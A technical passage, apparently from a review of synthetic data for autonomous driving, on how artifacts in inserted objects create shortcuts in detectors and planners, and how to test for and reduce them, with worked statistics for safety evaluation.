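The testers also make artifact-only edits at 200 places on empty road and pavement. The detector falsely detects a wheelchair user in 12 of the edited regions, but in only one of the same regions before editing. In the least favourable case, that one region is not among the 12, so the edits created 12 false detections and removed one. If the edits had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in about 0.3% of tests.

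In this example, artifacts seldom cause a detection by themselves, but they often determine the result when the detector is unsure about a person. The 48 people matter more for safety than the false detections, because the detector misses them when they appear as a vehicle's camera would record them.

However, re-insertion gives this detector an extra cue that it won't have on the road, so 92% isn't the recall that a detector without the shortcut would achieve. If the developer retrained it on data in which artifacts don't predict the label, it might find more than 140 of the 200 people in the original photos, but the test can't show how many.

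The testers still need the control detector. Suppose it finds 110 people as photographed and 116 after re-insertion, a gain of 3 points. Training on inserted objects would then account for about 19 of the 22 points. This estimate is rough because the control detector initially missed more people, which left it more room to improve. If the control detector had also gained 22 points, re-insertion would probably be making people easier for any detector to find.

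If re-insertion left recall unchanged, the testers would have no sign of an artifact shortcut and would need another explanation for the 60 people the detector misses, such as a domain gap or a missing context cue. A fall in recall would suggest that re-insertion had damaged the objects.

### Plain ovals in street scenes

Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test on detectors in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* They inpainted unusual objects into street photographs to find out which ones open-vocabulary detectors overlook. In early trials, one such detector, Grounding DINO, found the generated objects rather easily, and the researchers wanted to know whether it was responding to the objects or only to traces of the editing.

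In one study, researchers used 179 photographs from Lost and Found, each with one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels, and ran Grounding DINO on them with the prompt "object on the street". In one test, they covered the object with a plain white or grey oval, which has a sharp edge but no detail inside. In another, they covered it with a patch of road copied from the same scene. They also collected inpainted images in which the generator had removed the object and left only background. The table includes their results for real and inpainted objects with the same prompt.

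| What the image contains | Images | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Real object | 179 | 162 (91%) |
| Inpainted object | 3,539 | 2,605 (74%) |
| White oval | 179 | 175 (98%) |
| Grey oval | 179 | 162 (91%) |
| Copied piece of road | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| Failed inpainting without an object | 21 | 0 |

Grounding DINO detected white ovals more often than real objects. Mütze and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean only the edges matter, but they conclude from the ovals it missed and the other tests that the content matters too.

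The ovals are a poor test of whether the detector relies on artifacts. A person asked to point out an object on the street would probably point to a large white disc too, so detecting one isn't clearly a mistake. An oval also differs from the road in colour across its whole area. The copied pieces of road are a better test because they have a cut edge but look like the road around them. The detector responded to only one of 16, so a sharp edge with little contrast is evidently not enough to trigger it.

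The failed inpaintings are strictly artifact-only edits, because the generator processed the area but left no object. None of the 21 triggered a detection, but with so few images, the true detection rate could be as high as 13%. A detector that responded to 6% of such edits, as in the invented example, would have a 27% chance of responding to none of the 21.

The researchers also noticed that inpainted objects were often brighter than their surroundings. They replaced the brightest pixels with the average colour of the area around the object and ran the detector again. They don't give counts, but the detector's confidence mostly stayed about the same or rose in the examples they examined. This suggests that the detector didn't rely on the brightness to find the objects.

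The experiment is useful as a baseline because it shows how Grounding DINO, which hadn't trained on these inserted objects, responds to the edits. It can't show whether training on such data creates a shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues later trained a detector on 10,702 inpainted street images, and repeating the test on that detector would show whether the training had made it more sensitive to traces of inpainting.

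Mütze and colleagues also found that an object's location strongly affects whether a detector finds it. They inpainted four sets of objects in the same places in the same scenes, using different settings for each set. The number of missed objects per scene had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 between these sets, and of 0.44 to 0.61 between these sets and the real objects. When they placed 2,000 objects at random positions in a single street scene, the misses clustered in certain areas. Testers who compare real objects in some places with edits in others could mistake an effect of location for an effect of artifacts, a problem that matched pairs avoid.

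### A planner trained to brake for inserted objects

*ReactBench-AD* studies planners, which turn camera images into a path for the vehicle, and includes a training experiment with precautions against an artifact shortcut. The researchers rendered pedestrians and cars into the vehicle's path and found that six recent planners braked too little or not at all.

One possible explanation was that the planners didn't recognise the rendered objects or dismissed them as artifacts. To check this, the researchers ran D-FINE-X, a standard object detector trained on ordinary photographs, on the edited front-camera images. They counted an object as found if the detector reported a person or car at its location with at least 0.5 confidence and reported none there in the original image. The detector found 99.3% of the objects. The lowest rate was about 96%, for the most distant pedestrians in one of the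 two datasets.

As a second check, the researchers tested three of the planners on real images with a stationary vehicle ahead. Only 6% to 7% of their plans were safe, so the artificial look of the inserted objects can't fully explain the planners' failures.

The researchers then tried to teach one planner, ReCogDrive, to brake. It receives the current front-camera image, the vehicle's recent motion and a driving command, and plans the next four seconds. To keep artifacts from becoming a cue to brake, the researchers made two kinds of edited scene:

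- In 11,742 hazardous scenes, a pedestrian or car was in the vehicle's path.
- In 11,742 benign scenes, the same 3D model was about 4 metres to the side, at least a metre clear of the vehicle's path.

Each pass through the data also included 11,742 unedited scenes. In the benign and unedited scenes, the planner learned to follow the path that the recorded vehicle had taken. For the hazardous scenes, the researchers calculated a path that brakes with a constant deceleration of

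a = min(v² / (2 · s), 8 m/s²)

where v is the vehicle's speed and s the distance to a point one metre short of the object. At 10 metres per second with 10 metres to stop, the deceleration is 5 m/s². The researchers retrained only the part of the planner that produces the path, for three passes through the data.

Researchers measured how much safer a planner's plans became when it could see an inserted object. The planner made one plan from the original image and one from the edited image, and the researchers checked both plans against the inserted object. A plan is safe if it causes no collision and stays in the drivable area. The safety gain is the percentage of safe plans from the edited images minus the percentage from the original images.

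| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted pedestrians and cars, 3,228 scenes | Safety gain | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Inserted animals, 291 scenes | Safety gain | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Real stationary vehicles, 308 scenes | Safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |

The planner did not become more cautious everywhere. Its score on a standard test of ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0, and it shortened its planned path by 20% or more in 0.9% of the unedited versions of the 3,228 scenes.

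The animals were a camel, a horse, a cow, a roe deer and a sheep, none of which appeared in training. The result suggests that the planner's braking wasn't tied to particular models of people and cars. But the researchers inserted them with the same pipeline, so the animals carried similar artifacts. The benign scenes trained the planner not to brake for artifacts beside its path, but no training scene had artifacts in its path without an object. A planner that had learned to brake for artifacts in its path would also brake for the animals. Adding artifacts without an object to the road ahead would test whether the planner had learned this.

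The real scenes provide stronger evidence. In the recordings, the vehicle was stopped or moving slowly behind a stationary one. The researchers left the images unchanged and altered only the speed and past motion given to the planner, so that a collision appeared to be half a second to two seconds away. More than half of the retrained planner's plans were safe, even though these images contained no insertion artifacts.

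The odds calculation predicts a worse result. All the hazardous training scenes contained artifacts, as did half of the others, so p is 1 and r is 0.5. An ideal classifier would double its odds of an emergency when it found an artifact and rule out an emergency when it found none. The benign scenes with artifacts make artifacts a much weaker reason to brake, but they don't stop the planner from learning that images without artifacts are safe. The planner braked in the real scenes, so it hadn't fully adopted this rule.

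The planner may still depend partly on artifacts. The safety gain for inserted objects and the percentage of safe plans in real scenes are different measures, so they can't show whether the planner brakes more readily for inserted cars than for real ones. Re-inserting the stationary vehicles in the 308 real scenes would provide matched pairs for that comparison. All the real hazards were vehicles, so the test doesn't measure how the planner responds to real pedestrians or animals. All 308 scenes also required braking, and the researchers don't report how the planner behaves on an open road with the same altered speed. That result would show whether the unusual motion data contributed to the braking.

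*ReactBench-AD* reports no training run without the benign scenes, which were included to guard against the shortcut, so it does not show that the shortcut would otherwise have occurred. It also reports no results on new benign scenes, so it is unclear how well the precaution worked. The benign scenes differed from the hazardous ones in more than position, because the inserted cars faced the opposite way and the walking pedestrians moved alongside the vehicle's path instead of across it. The planner could have used these differences to decide when to brake.

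This precaution would not work for a detector. When a pedestrian moves out of the vehicle's path, a planner should drive on instead of braking, but a detector should still label the pedestrian. The benign scenes would only give the detector more examples in which artifacts and objects occur together. The detector needs edits that leave artifacts but no object.

### Looking for artifacts inside the network

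Testers can study the detector's internal features, or use a simpler network to infer what the detector may have learned. These methods are useful when testers want to find artifacts they haven't thought of, or lack the software that inserted the objects. They can identify possible shortcuts, but testers usually still need edited images to confirm them.

One method is to train a small classifier to predict from a detector's internal features whether an object is real or inserted. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain information about insertion, but the detector may not use it. Similarly, Beery and colleagues found separate clusters of real and simulated deer, which didn't establish whether the model used the difference. If the classifier fails, the information may still be present in a form it can't extract. Matched pairs would make the test more specific, because the classifier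 couldn't separate the objects by pose or surroundings.

Attribution maps, heatmaps like those that revealed the source tag in horse photographs, are harder to interpret when the artifact is a seam. The tag was easy to identify because it was away from the horse, but a seam follows the object's outline. If the map highlights the edge of a wheelchair user, the detector may be using the seam or the person's shape. As Rosenzweig and colleagues point out, many common attribution methods also require access to the network's internal calculations, which outside testers may not have.

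Their own method needs only the network's outputs and its training data. To find shortcuts in a classifier that decides whether a street image contains a car, they used their patch-based classifier, which treated kerbs and rubbish bins as evidence for a car, as a proxy. They trained it on the same images, using patches of 17 by 17 pixels. They then selected the highest-scoring patches that contained no part of a car and copied each one to 198 positions in its own image. If a copy made the original classifier detect a car, the two networks probably shared that shortcut.

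On average, a selected patch changed the classifier's answer at 20.6 positions, compared with 11.9 for a random patch without a car. Because pasting also creates edges, Rosenzweig and colleagues tested two controls, a patch with its pixels shuffled and a patch filled with its average colour. These controls, which approximate edits that add only artifacts, changed the answer at between 5 and 8 positions. The researchers conclude that edges and other artifacts explain only a small part of the effect. However, that part is a quarter to two fifths of the total, even though the classifier had never trained on pasted patches.

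A developer could train such a proxy on the images with inserted wheelchair users and check whether patches containing only a seam score highly. The proxy would probably miss artifacts that are visible only across a larger area, such as light from the wrong direction. The proxy and the detector may also learn different shortcuts, so the developer still has to test each suspected shortcut on the detector itself. The published experiment tested image classification, and a detector that also has to locate objects may respond differently.

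A more recent approach uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that translate another network's internal activity into a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a red traffic light. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a planner with a single front camera and obtained 384 features, with at most 24 active in any one scene.

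To find out what a driving model's features respond to, researchers used an image editor to produce 615 edited images, with changes such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian. They recorded how each feature changed while the vehicle's motion and route stayed the same. They then strengthened individual features directly and measured whether the planner braked more. For edits that should make a vehicle stop, the effect on braking was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.172.

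Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect edits may have distorted the results. In one of their examples, the editor added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. Because the same editor produced all the edited images, a feature that seems to respond to pedestrians could partly be responding to traces of editing. The researchers describe no artifact-only control, such as scenes the editor redrew without changing their content.

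Making opposite edits partly tests whether a model relies on artifacts. In the published examples, changing a traffic light from green to red shortened the planned path, and changing one from red to green lengthened it. Both edits should leave similar artifacts, so a planner that responded only to those would have changed its path in the same direction both times. The planner also hadn't trained on edited images, so it couldn't have learned a shortcut from them.

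For a detector trained on inserted objects, researchers could look for features that become active when they re-insert real wheelchair users. They could then switch off such a feature and repeat the matched-pair test. If the 48 additional detections in the invented example disappeared, but the detector still found the 140 people it had found in the original photographs, this would be strong evidence that the detector relied on artifacts through that feature. Even if they found no such feature, the detector might still use artifacts, because the information could be spread over many features.

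## Training so that artifacts do not predict the label

A developer whose detector relies on insertion artifacts can change the artifacts, the inserted share p, the background artifact rate r, or the network's ability to use the artifacts. Varied blending, style alignment and added noise all change the artifacts. The first two raised scores in earlier experiments, while added noise helped on rough roads but made results worse in snow. To use these methods, the developer has to know which artifact to correct, whereas the other remedies could also work on artifacts that nobody has noticed.

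### Artifact-only edits and distractors

Developers can also train on edits that leave artifacts but add no object, and count the edited regions as background. They can likewise insert distractors, such as suitcases, without labeling them. Both methods make artifacts more common in the background and so less predictive of the label, much as the benign scenes in *ReactBench-AD* made artifacts a weaker reason to brake.

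Suppose the detector learns from 100 background regions per image, or 100,000 in the 1,000 training images. One edit per image brings r to about 0.01, and ten bring it to 0.1. By the earlier odds calculation, this prevents most false alarms but hardly any misses. To keep the odds for a real wheelchair user from falling by more than half, the developer needs

(1 − p) / (1 − r) ≥ 1/2, which means r ≥ 2p − 1

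When the inserted share is 0.9, r must be at least 0.8, which means 80 edits in every image. When the share is 0.5, no edits are needed.

For some traces, such as the smoothing caused by an autoencoder, the developer can process whole images instead of single regions. If the training data include 9,000 ordinary street scenes as well as the 900 images with inserted users, processing only those 900 gives an r of just 0.09. The developer would also have to process 8,100 of the ordinary scenes to raise r to 0.9.

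A direct test would be to train the same detector with and without artifact-only edits, but no one seems to have published this comparison. The nearest evidence comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who filled in gaps in virus images, and Ho and colleagues, who filled in gaps in LiDAR scans, both for other purposes.

Dwibedi and colleagues write that the distractors in their kitchen experiments discouraged the detector from relying on boundary artifacts. But the effect varied widely between products. Adding distractors raised AP from 62.9 to 77.1 for a brand of crisps but lowered it from 66.2 to 55.6 for a sauce. All the products had the same kinds of seam, so seams alone can't explain the difference. The sauce may have looked too much like one of the distractors.

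In driving, a distractor also teaches the detector to ignore similar objects. That may be acceptable for a suitcase on the pavement, but a detector for unknown obstacles has to report a suitcase on the road. In place of distractors, such a detector has to be trained with edits that leave no object behind.

*An Annotation Saved is an Annotation Earned* (2019) compared two backgrounds for rendered objects that covered 20% of each image. In one, a real photograph filled 70% of the image and rendered clutter filled 10% (r = 0.125 by area). In the other, rendered clutter filled the whole background (r = 1). The detector trained on the fully rendered images did better. Traces of rendering could help locate the objects only in the mixed images, which would explain the result, but the detector may also have learned from the additional clutter to tell more objects apart.

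### Giving real examples more weight

If the loss counts each real wheelchair user w times, the effective inserted share is

p = 900 / (900 + 100 · w)

Giving the real images a weight of 9 lowers the share of pasted objects to 0.5, and a weight of 81 lowers it to 0.1. At such weights, the detector can reduce its loss by memorising the 100 real images. In the camera-trap study, repeating the 44 real images of deer gave worse results than adding nothing. Leaving out pasted objects for the last few epochs reduces their share to zero during those epochs, and doing so added 1.3 points of mAP in one LiDAR experiment.

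Qraitem and colleagues train a classifier first on generated images alone, balanced so that the background doesn't predict the animal, and then on real images alone. They measure reliance on shortcuts with worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and background that the classifier handles worst. On real pictures of dogs and birds, it was 72.6% with this method, 59.6% with the order reversed, and 59.5% and 48.9% with two ways of mixing the real and generated images.

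This result doesn't carry over directly to inserted objects. The first-stage images were entirely generated, so the presence of artifacts couldn't predict the class. An image with a pasted wheelchair user has artifacts only around that user. A first stage using such images would have p = 1 and r near 0, the worst case for shortcut learning, and training on real images would then have to undo any shortcut the model had learned.

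A few real images can sometimes help a lot. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), a study of industrial parts, adding five real images to the synthetic training data was enough to reach an mAP above 98% on two datasets, at an overlap threshold of 50%. But the parts vary much less than wheelchair users do, and the improvement may come from a smaller domain gap.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features z that the earlier layers extract:

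score = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + … + b

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network relying on a shortcut has often learned the intended features too but gives them too little weight. They trained a network on a version of the Waterbirds data in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against a plain grey background, so it had learned to recognise the birds.

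Their remedy starts with a normally trained network. They replace its last layer and train only the new one, on a small held-out set with equally many images of each combination of class and cue. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The table compares the method with training on a balanced subset of the original data and with Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. CelebA contains portraits, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the training data.

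| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Balanced subset | 89.1% | – | 85.6% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Mean accuracy fell because the shortcut had helped with the common combinations. This matters less for insertion artifacts, which don't occur on the road.

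A developer who has trained a model on images with inserted objects could retrain its last layer on only the unedited images. These contain no artifacts, so the new layer has to recognise wheelchair users by other features. The developer must know which images are unedited but doesn't need to know what the artifacts look like. With only 100 real wheelchair users to learn from, the new layer could still overfit.

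The method also depends on what the earlier layers have learned. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment, which joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks. A new last layer could identify the vehicle with high accuracy when the digit matched it in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when the digit always matched. An inserted share of 1, as in most outlier exposure, is therefore riskier than a share of 0.9. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that useful information can disappear before the last layer. They retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

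Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested a cue that occurs in only one class, as insertion artifacts usually do. Nearly half of the benign skin lesions in their data had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. To balance the retraining set, they added patches to 60 malignant images, which resembles artifact-only editing. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%.

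They also found units in the network that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when one was present. The new last layer kept some of these units. This may do little harm with inserted objects, because such a unit would respond to the wheelchair user on a real street, where there is no insertion artifact.

The closest test in traffic detection is *UnrealEvent* (2026), which uses event cameras, sensors that record changes in brightness. The researchers trained a detector on synthetic recordings, then froze its feature extractor and retrained the rest on 2,436 real images. The detector scored 0.481, compared with 0.496 when they retrained every layer and about 0.501 for a detector trained from scratch on the same real images. The features learned from synthetic data gave no advantage once this many real images were available. The experiment doesn't show whether retraining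 removed a shortcut.

### Freezing layers trained on real photographs

Another option is to stop the early layers from learning the artifacts. Lepetit, Hinterstoisser and colleagues (2017), in *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning*, rendered ten objects, such as toys and household items, into real photographs. They froze the weights of a feature extractor trained on ImageNet and trained only the remaining layers of the detector on the edited images. The table gives the mAP on about 1,000 real images from each of two cameras.

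| Camera and feature extractor | Rendered objects, all layers trained | Rendered objects, extractor frozen | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGrey, InceptionResnet | 37.4 | 72.5 | 76.4 |
| PtGrey, Resnet101 | 24.3 | 68.7 | 74.2 |
| Asus, InceptionResnet | 0.0 | 61.7 | 71.9 |
| Asus, Resnet101 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 68.1 |

The scores of zero match the odds calculation for an inserted share of 1. But a severe domain gap could also produce them, and the difference between the cameras shows that image statistics mattered.

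Unfreezing the extractor later undid much of the benefit on the Asus images. After 1.2 million steps with InceptionResnet frozen, training all layers reduced the mAP from 61.7 to 6.1 on those images, but only from 72.5 to 70.9 on the PtGrey images.

Lepetit and colleagues also photographed real objects and made 1,000 matching images by overlaying a rendering in the same pose. Features of the two versions were more similar with the frozen extractor than with one trained on rendered objects. This is consistent with frozen layers responding less to traces of rendering, although the distance between features also depends on their overall scale, which training can change. With the frozen extractor, mixing several kinds of blending brought no significant improvement, but blurring the object and its border helped greatly, so freezing evidently didn't make the detector insensitive to every artifact.

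More recent evidence on freezing the feature extractor is mixed. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) describes a model that estimates a spacecraft's orientation after training on synthetic images. Training the last block of the feature extractor instead of freezing it reduced the average error on two sets of real images from 1.99 to 1.53 radians and from 1.76 to 1.17. A random guess would be off by about 2.2 radians, so the frozen features provided little useful information. Layers trained to name objects in photographs may not record orientation well enough. A wheelchair detector needs features closer to those learned from ImageNet, so freezing may suit it better.

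### Shape bias in transformer detectors

The type of network may also affect which artifacts a detector learns. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels first and tend to rely on texture, whereas transformers relate distant parts of an image in their early layers and tend to rely more on shape. In *Improving Object Detector Training on Synthetic Data*, Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues (2024) reasoned that transformers should learn more from 3D models because these models reproduce shape better than texture.

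One study trained detectors on 1,600 images of 3D vehicle models in front of real photographs, with one model for each of four vehicle types. On 333 real images, a transformer called Swin-S reached an mAP of 94.8 at a required overlap of half, compared with 78.0 for a convolutional network of similar size and 87.5 for one nearly twice as large. In another experiment, Swin-S was trained on images from a computer game and tested on real drone images. Stronger augmentation, such as combining several images into one, raised its mAP from 7.8 to 16.2, so the training procedure can matter as much as the architecture.

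Ruis and colleagues didn't measure shape bias, and they note that Swin has less of it than some other transformers, so Swin's advantage could have other causes. Shape bias would also offer little protection against artifacts that cover the whole object, such as wrong colour or size. A network that relies on shape might still use a seam, because a seam follows the object's outline.

### Domain-adversarial training

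The most direct way to limit what a network can use is to train its features so that they don't indicate whether an object is inserted. In domain-adversarial training, a feature extractor F supplies both the detector's output layers D and an additional classifier A. The classifier learns to predict the source s, which is either "real" or "inserted", by minimising its own loss L_source. The feature extractor and the output layers meanwhile minimise

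L_detection(D(F(x)), y) − λ · L_source(A(F(x)), s)

Because of the minus sign, training favors features from which A can't predict the source. The constant λ sets the weight of this term relative to detection accuracy. If training succeeds completely, real and inserted wheelchair users produce the same distribution of features, and a real wheelchair user no longer gets a lower score for lacking the artifact.

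The risk arises when the share of inserted people differs by class. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 wheelchair users, of whom 900 are inserted, and 10,000 other pedestrians, of whom 100 are inserted. Without any information about a person, A does best by always predicting "real", which is wrong for 9% of the people. If the features show who uses a wheelchair, A can predict "inserted" for wheelchair users and "real" for everyone else, which lowers the error to 1.8% without using any artifacts. The loss therefore trains the extractor to discard the features that distinguish wheelchair users from other pedestrians.

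A similar problem arose in the work of Savkin and colleagues, where the generator erased the inserted pedestrians, and separate discriminators solved it. A developer could likewise train A within each class, so that it compares inserted wheelchair users only with real ones. Even then, if all the inserted users are in full view and many real ones are half-hidden, the loss discourages features that encode how much of a person is visible. None of the experiments on inserted road objects described so far used this method, so its benefit for such objects is uncertain.

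### Costs and remaining failures

| Remedy | Main cost | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the artifacts | Extra processing, which can damage the object or do harm in some weather | Artifacts the developer hasn't noticed |
| Artifact-only edits | Little for a few edits per image, much for dozens | Missed real objects, unless r comes close to p |
| Distractors | Additional objects, which the detector learns to ignore | Missed real objects, and real hazards that resemble a distractor |
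| More weight for real examples | Less influence for the variety in the inserted objects | Memorised real examples |
| New last layer | Held-out real images | Object features that the earlier layers never learned |
| Frozen early layers | Less adaptation to the task | Artifacts that the frozen layers already encode, such as wrong colour |
| Transformer with a shape bias | A change of network and augmentation | Wrong size, missing shadows and outlines that include a seam |
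| Domain-adversarial training | An additional classifier, and enough real examples of each class | Lost object features if the inserted share differs by class |

Several of these remedies use the same 100 real wheelchair users, whom the developer also needs for testing. The worked example of a matched-pair test required 200 people who did not appear in the training data. A developer who trains on every real image may improve the detector but be unable to show the improvement.

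## What this means for safety evaluation

Real images of wheelchair users are scarce, so a developer may insert synthetic wheelchair users into the test images as well as the training images. If the same software inserts both, the test images contain the same artifacts as the training images. A detector that relies on those artifacts then passes the test but still misses real wheelchair users on the street.

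### A good score on a mixed test set

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 wheelchair users, of whom 900 come from the software that produced the training data. The detector finds 882 of the inserted users and 70 of the 100 real ones, so its recall is 0.98 on inserted users and 0.70 on real ones. Over the whole test set, its recall is

0.9 · 0.98 + 0.1 · 0.70 = 0.952

If the requirement is 95%, the detector passes, although it misses three in ten real people.

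An overall recall of 95.2% on 900 inserted and 100 real road users is compatible with any recall on real users from 52% to 100%. If the detector found all 900 inserted users, it found only 52 of the real ones. If it found all 100 real users, it found 852 of the inserted ones. The large number of test objects makes the 95% confidence interval narrow, from about 93.9% to 96.5%, but the interval applies to a mix of real and inserted users that vehicles won't encounter on the road.

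A developer who uses this score to choose between versions can also pick the worse one. Suppose a new version finds 891 inserted road users and 62 real ones. Its overall recall is 95.3%, slightly higher than before, but it misses eight more of the 100 real people.

Reporting the two recalls separately exposes the gap of 28 points, and the matched pairs described earlier can help to explain it.

Another option is to insert the test objects by a different process. This helps only if the second process leaves different artifacts. Changing the street scenes or the random seed won't change the artifacts, and two different programs may leave the same ones if they share a component, such as an autoencoder, a library of 3D models or the software that cuts out the masks. If a developer trains on pasted objects and tests on rendered ones, a detector that relies on seams can't use them in the test,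 but one that relies on missing shadows may still pass because both methods can leave shadows out.

### What a test on real objects can prove

Real test objects avoid the problem, but a small number of them proves little. Let m be the fraction of real wheelchair users that the detector misses. If the test objects are independent, the probability of no misses among n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

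(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

If a test with n = 300 has no misses, the upper bound on the true miss rate is 1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have no misses less than 5% of the time. The table gives the upper bound for several results.

| Real objects tested | Misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
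| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Inserted objects don't count towards the sample size for estimating how often a detector misses real ones. If 270 of the 300 wheelchair users in a test set are inserted and the detector finds all 300, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for real users is 9.5%, because only 30 of the users are real.

A detector's true miss rate has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it would miss at least one of 300 people, and so fail, in 78% of tests. A developer who wants to allow for one miss and still show a rate below 1% needs 473 real objects, or 628 to allow for two.

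The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. At ten frames per second, 300 frames cover half a minute of video and may all show the same person. If the 300 images show 30 people ten times each, and the detector finds each person either in all ten images or in none, the bound is again close to 9.5%. The bound also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. If the images instead show 300 different people, 75 of them at night, and the detector finds all 75, the bound for night-time is 3.9%.

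### When a sound detector fails the test

Inserted objects can also make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector finds 97% of real wheelchair users, but one in ten inserted users looks so unrealistic that the detector misses them. If it finds 97% of the rest, its recall on inserted users is 0.9 · 0.97, or about 87%, and it could fail a test that it would have passed with real people.

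*Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* makes this objection to earlier tests with synthetic images, arguing that a failure on an image that doesn't look real may not reflect the detector's ability. Its method reconstructs vehicles in 3D from real photographs, estimates the new scene's perspective from its vanishing points, and adds the vehicles to empty spaces. This should prevent crude perspective errors, but the added vehicles can still have the wrong lighting or noise. The effect can be large, as Zeng and colleagues showed with their redrawn validation images.

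The usual response, adding the failed images to the training data, may turn this error into the more dangerous one. Recall on inserted users might then rise from 87% to 98% because the detector has learned to recognize the software's mistakes. This would look like a repair, although the detector's performance on real people was fine to begin with and has not improved. Before retraining, it makes sense to check whether the detector also misses similar people in similar positions in real photographs.

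### Checks that use inserted objects

Some tests don't judge how the detector handles the inserted object. Wang and Su proposed one in *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems* (2020). Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two outputs, so it can be used when nobody has labelled the correct answer. The software inserts an object into a photograph, and the detector processes both versions. Apart from detections of the inserted object, the results should be the same. If the detector reports a parked car in the original image but not after the software adds a wheelchair user three metres away, at least one of the two results is wrong.

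A detector that relies on artifacts can pass this test. The comparison leaves out the inserted wheelchair user, so the result is the same whether the detector finds the person by the wheels, by the seam or not at all. The comparison can also fail for reasons other than a detector error. The new object may cover part of the car, or an image generator may have altered the car slightly while redrawing the picture. Artifact-only edits can reveal such alterations. The matched pairs described earlier are also metamorphic tests, but they check a more useful relation, which is that re-inserting a real object in its own place shouldn't change whether the detector finds it.

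Comparing several detectors gives some information about the images themselves. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) describes a way to generate pictures of cars with controlled colour, angle, size and background. The pipeline cuts a car out of a photograph, recolours and rotates it with generative models, and places it on a plain colour or a generated street. The table gives each detector's error rate, as a percentage of images, for three of the combinations on plain backgrounds and the average for all combinations.

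| Car | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sports car on grey, turned by 50° | 70% | 50% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Small sedan on blue, side view | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black sports car on blue, turned by 90° | 98% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 83% |
| Average over all combinations | 59% | 30% | 17% | 27% | 7% |

Boreiko and colleagues argue that an error which occurs mostly in one detector can't come from the generation process. YOLOv5x6 recognised the small sports car every time, while Faster R-CNN got it wrong every time, most often calling it an aeroplane. This shows that the picture contains a recognisable car, but a trace of generation may still mislead one detector but not another, just as the source tag on the horse photographs influenced only one of two classifiers. When all five detectors fail, as with the black sports car, the comparison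 can't show whether the picture is faulty or the view is hard.

Many of the errors also appeared only within a very narrow range of viewing angles. FCOS labelled a purple coupé as a suitcase in all 16 versions of a foggy street, but recognised it in all 16 when the car was turned another 10 degrees. Testers would need photographs taken from almost exactly the same angle to confirm such an error on real cars.

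Benchmark designers can instead focus on the quality of the edits. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with 850 nuScenes scenes and 21 kinds of hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a collapsed road surface. A vision-language model, which processes images together with text, found 3,446 suitable combinations of scene and hazard. An image editor inserted the hazards, and a model reviewed each result for plausibility, visibility, agreement between cameras and preservation of the background. Of the edits, 3,181 passed. People inspected a random sample of 168 that had passed and accepted 163.

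The five rejections suggest that about 3% of the benchmark (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 7%), or about 95 edits, is faulty. That is a good result for visible errors. But people almost never notice fine noise, and Luo and colleagues don't report whether the model that reviewed the edits could detect it. An edit can therefore pass both reviews and still carry an artifact that a planner or detector could use.

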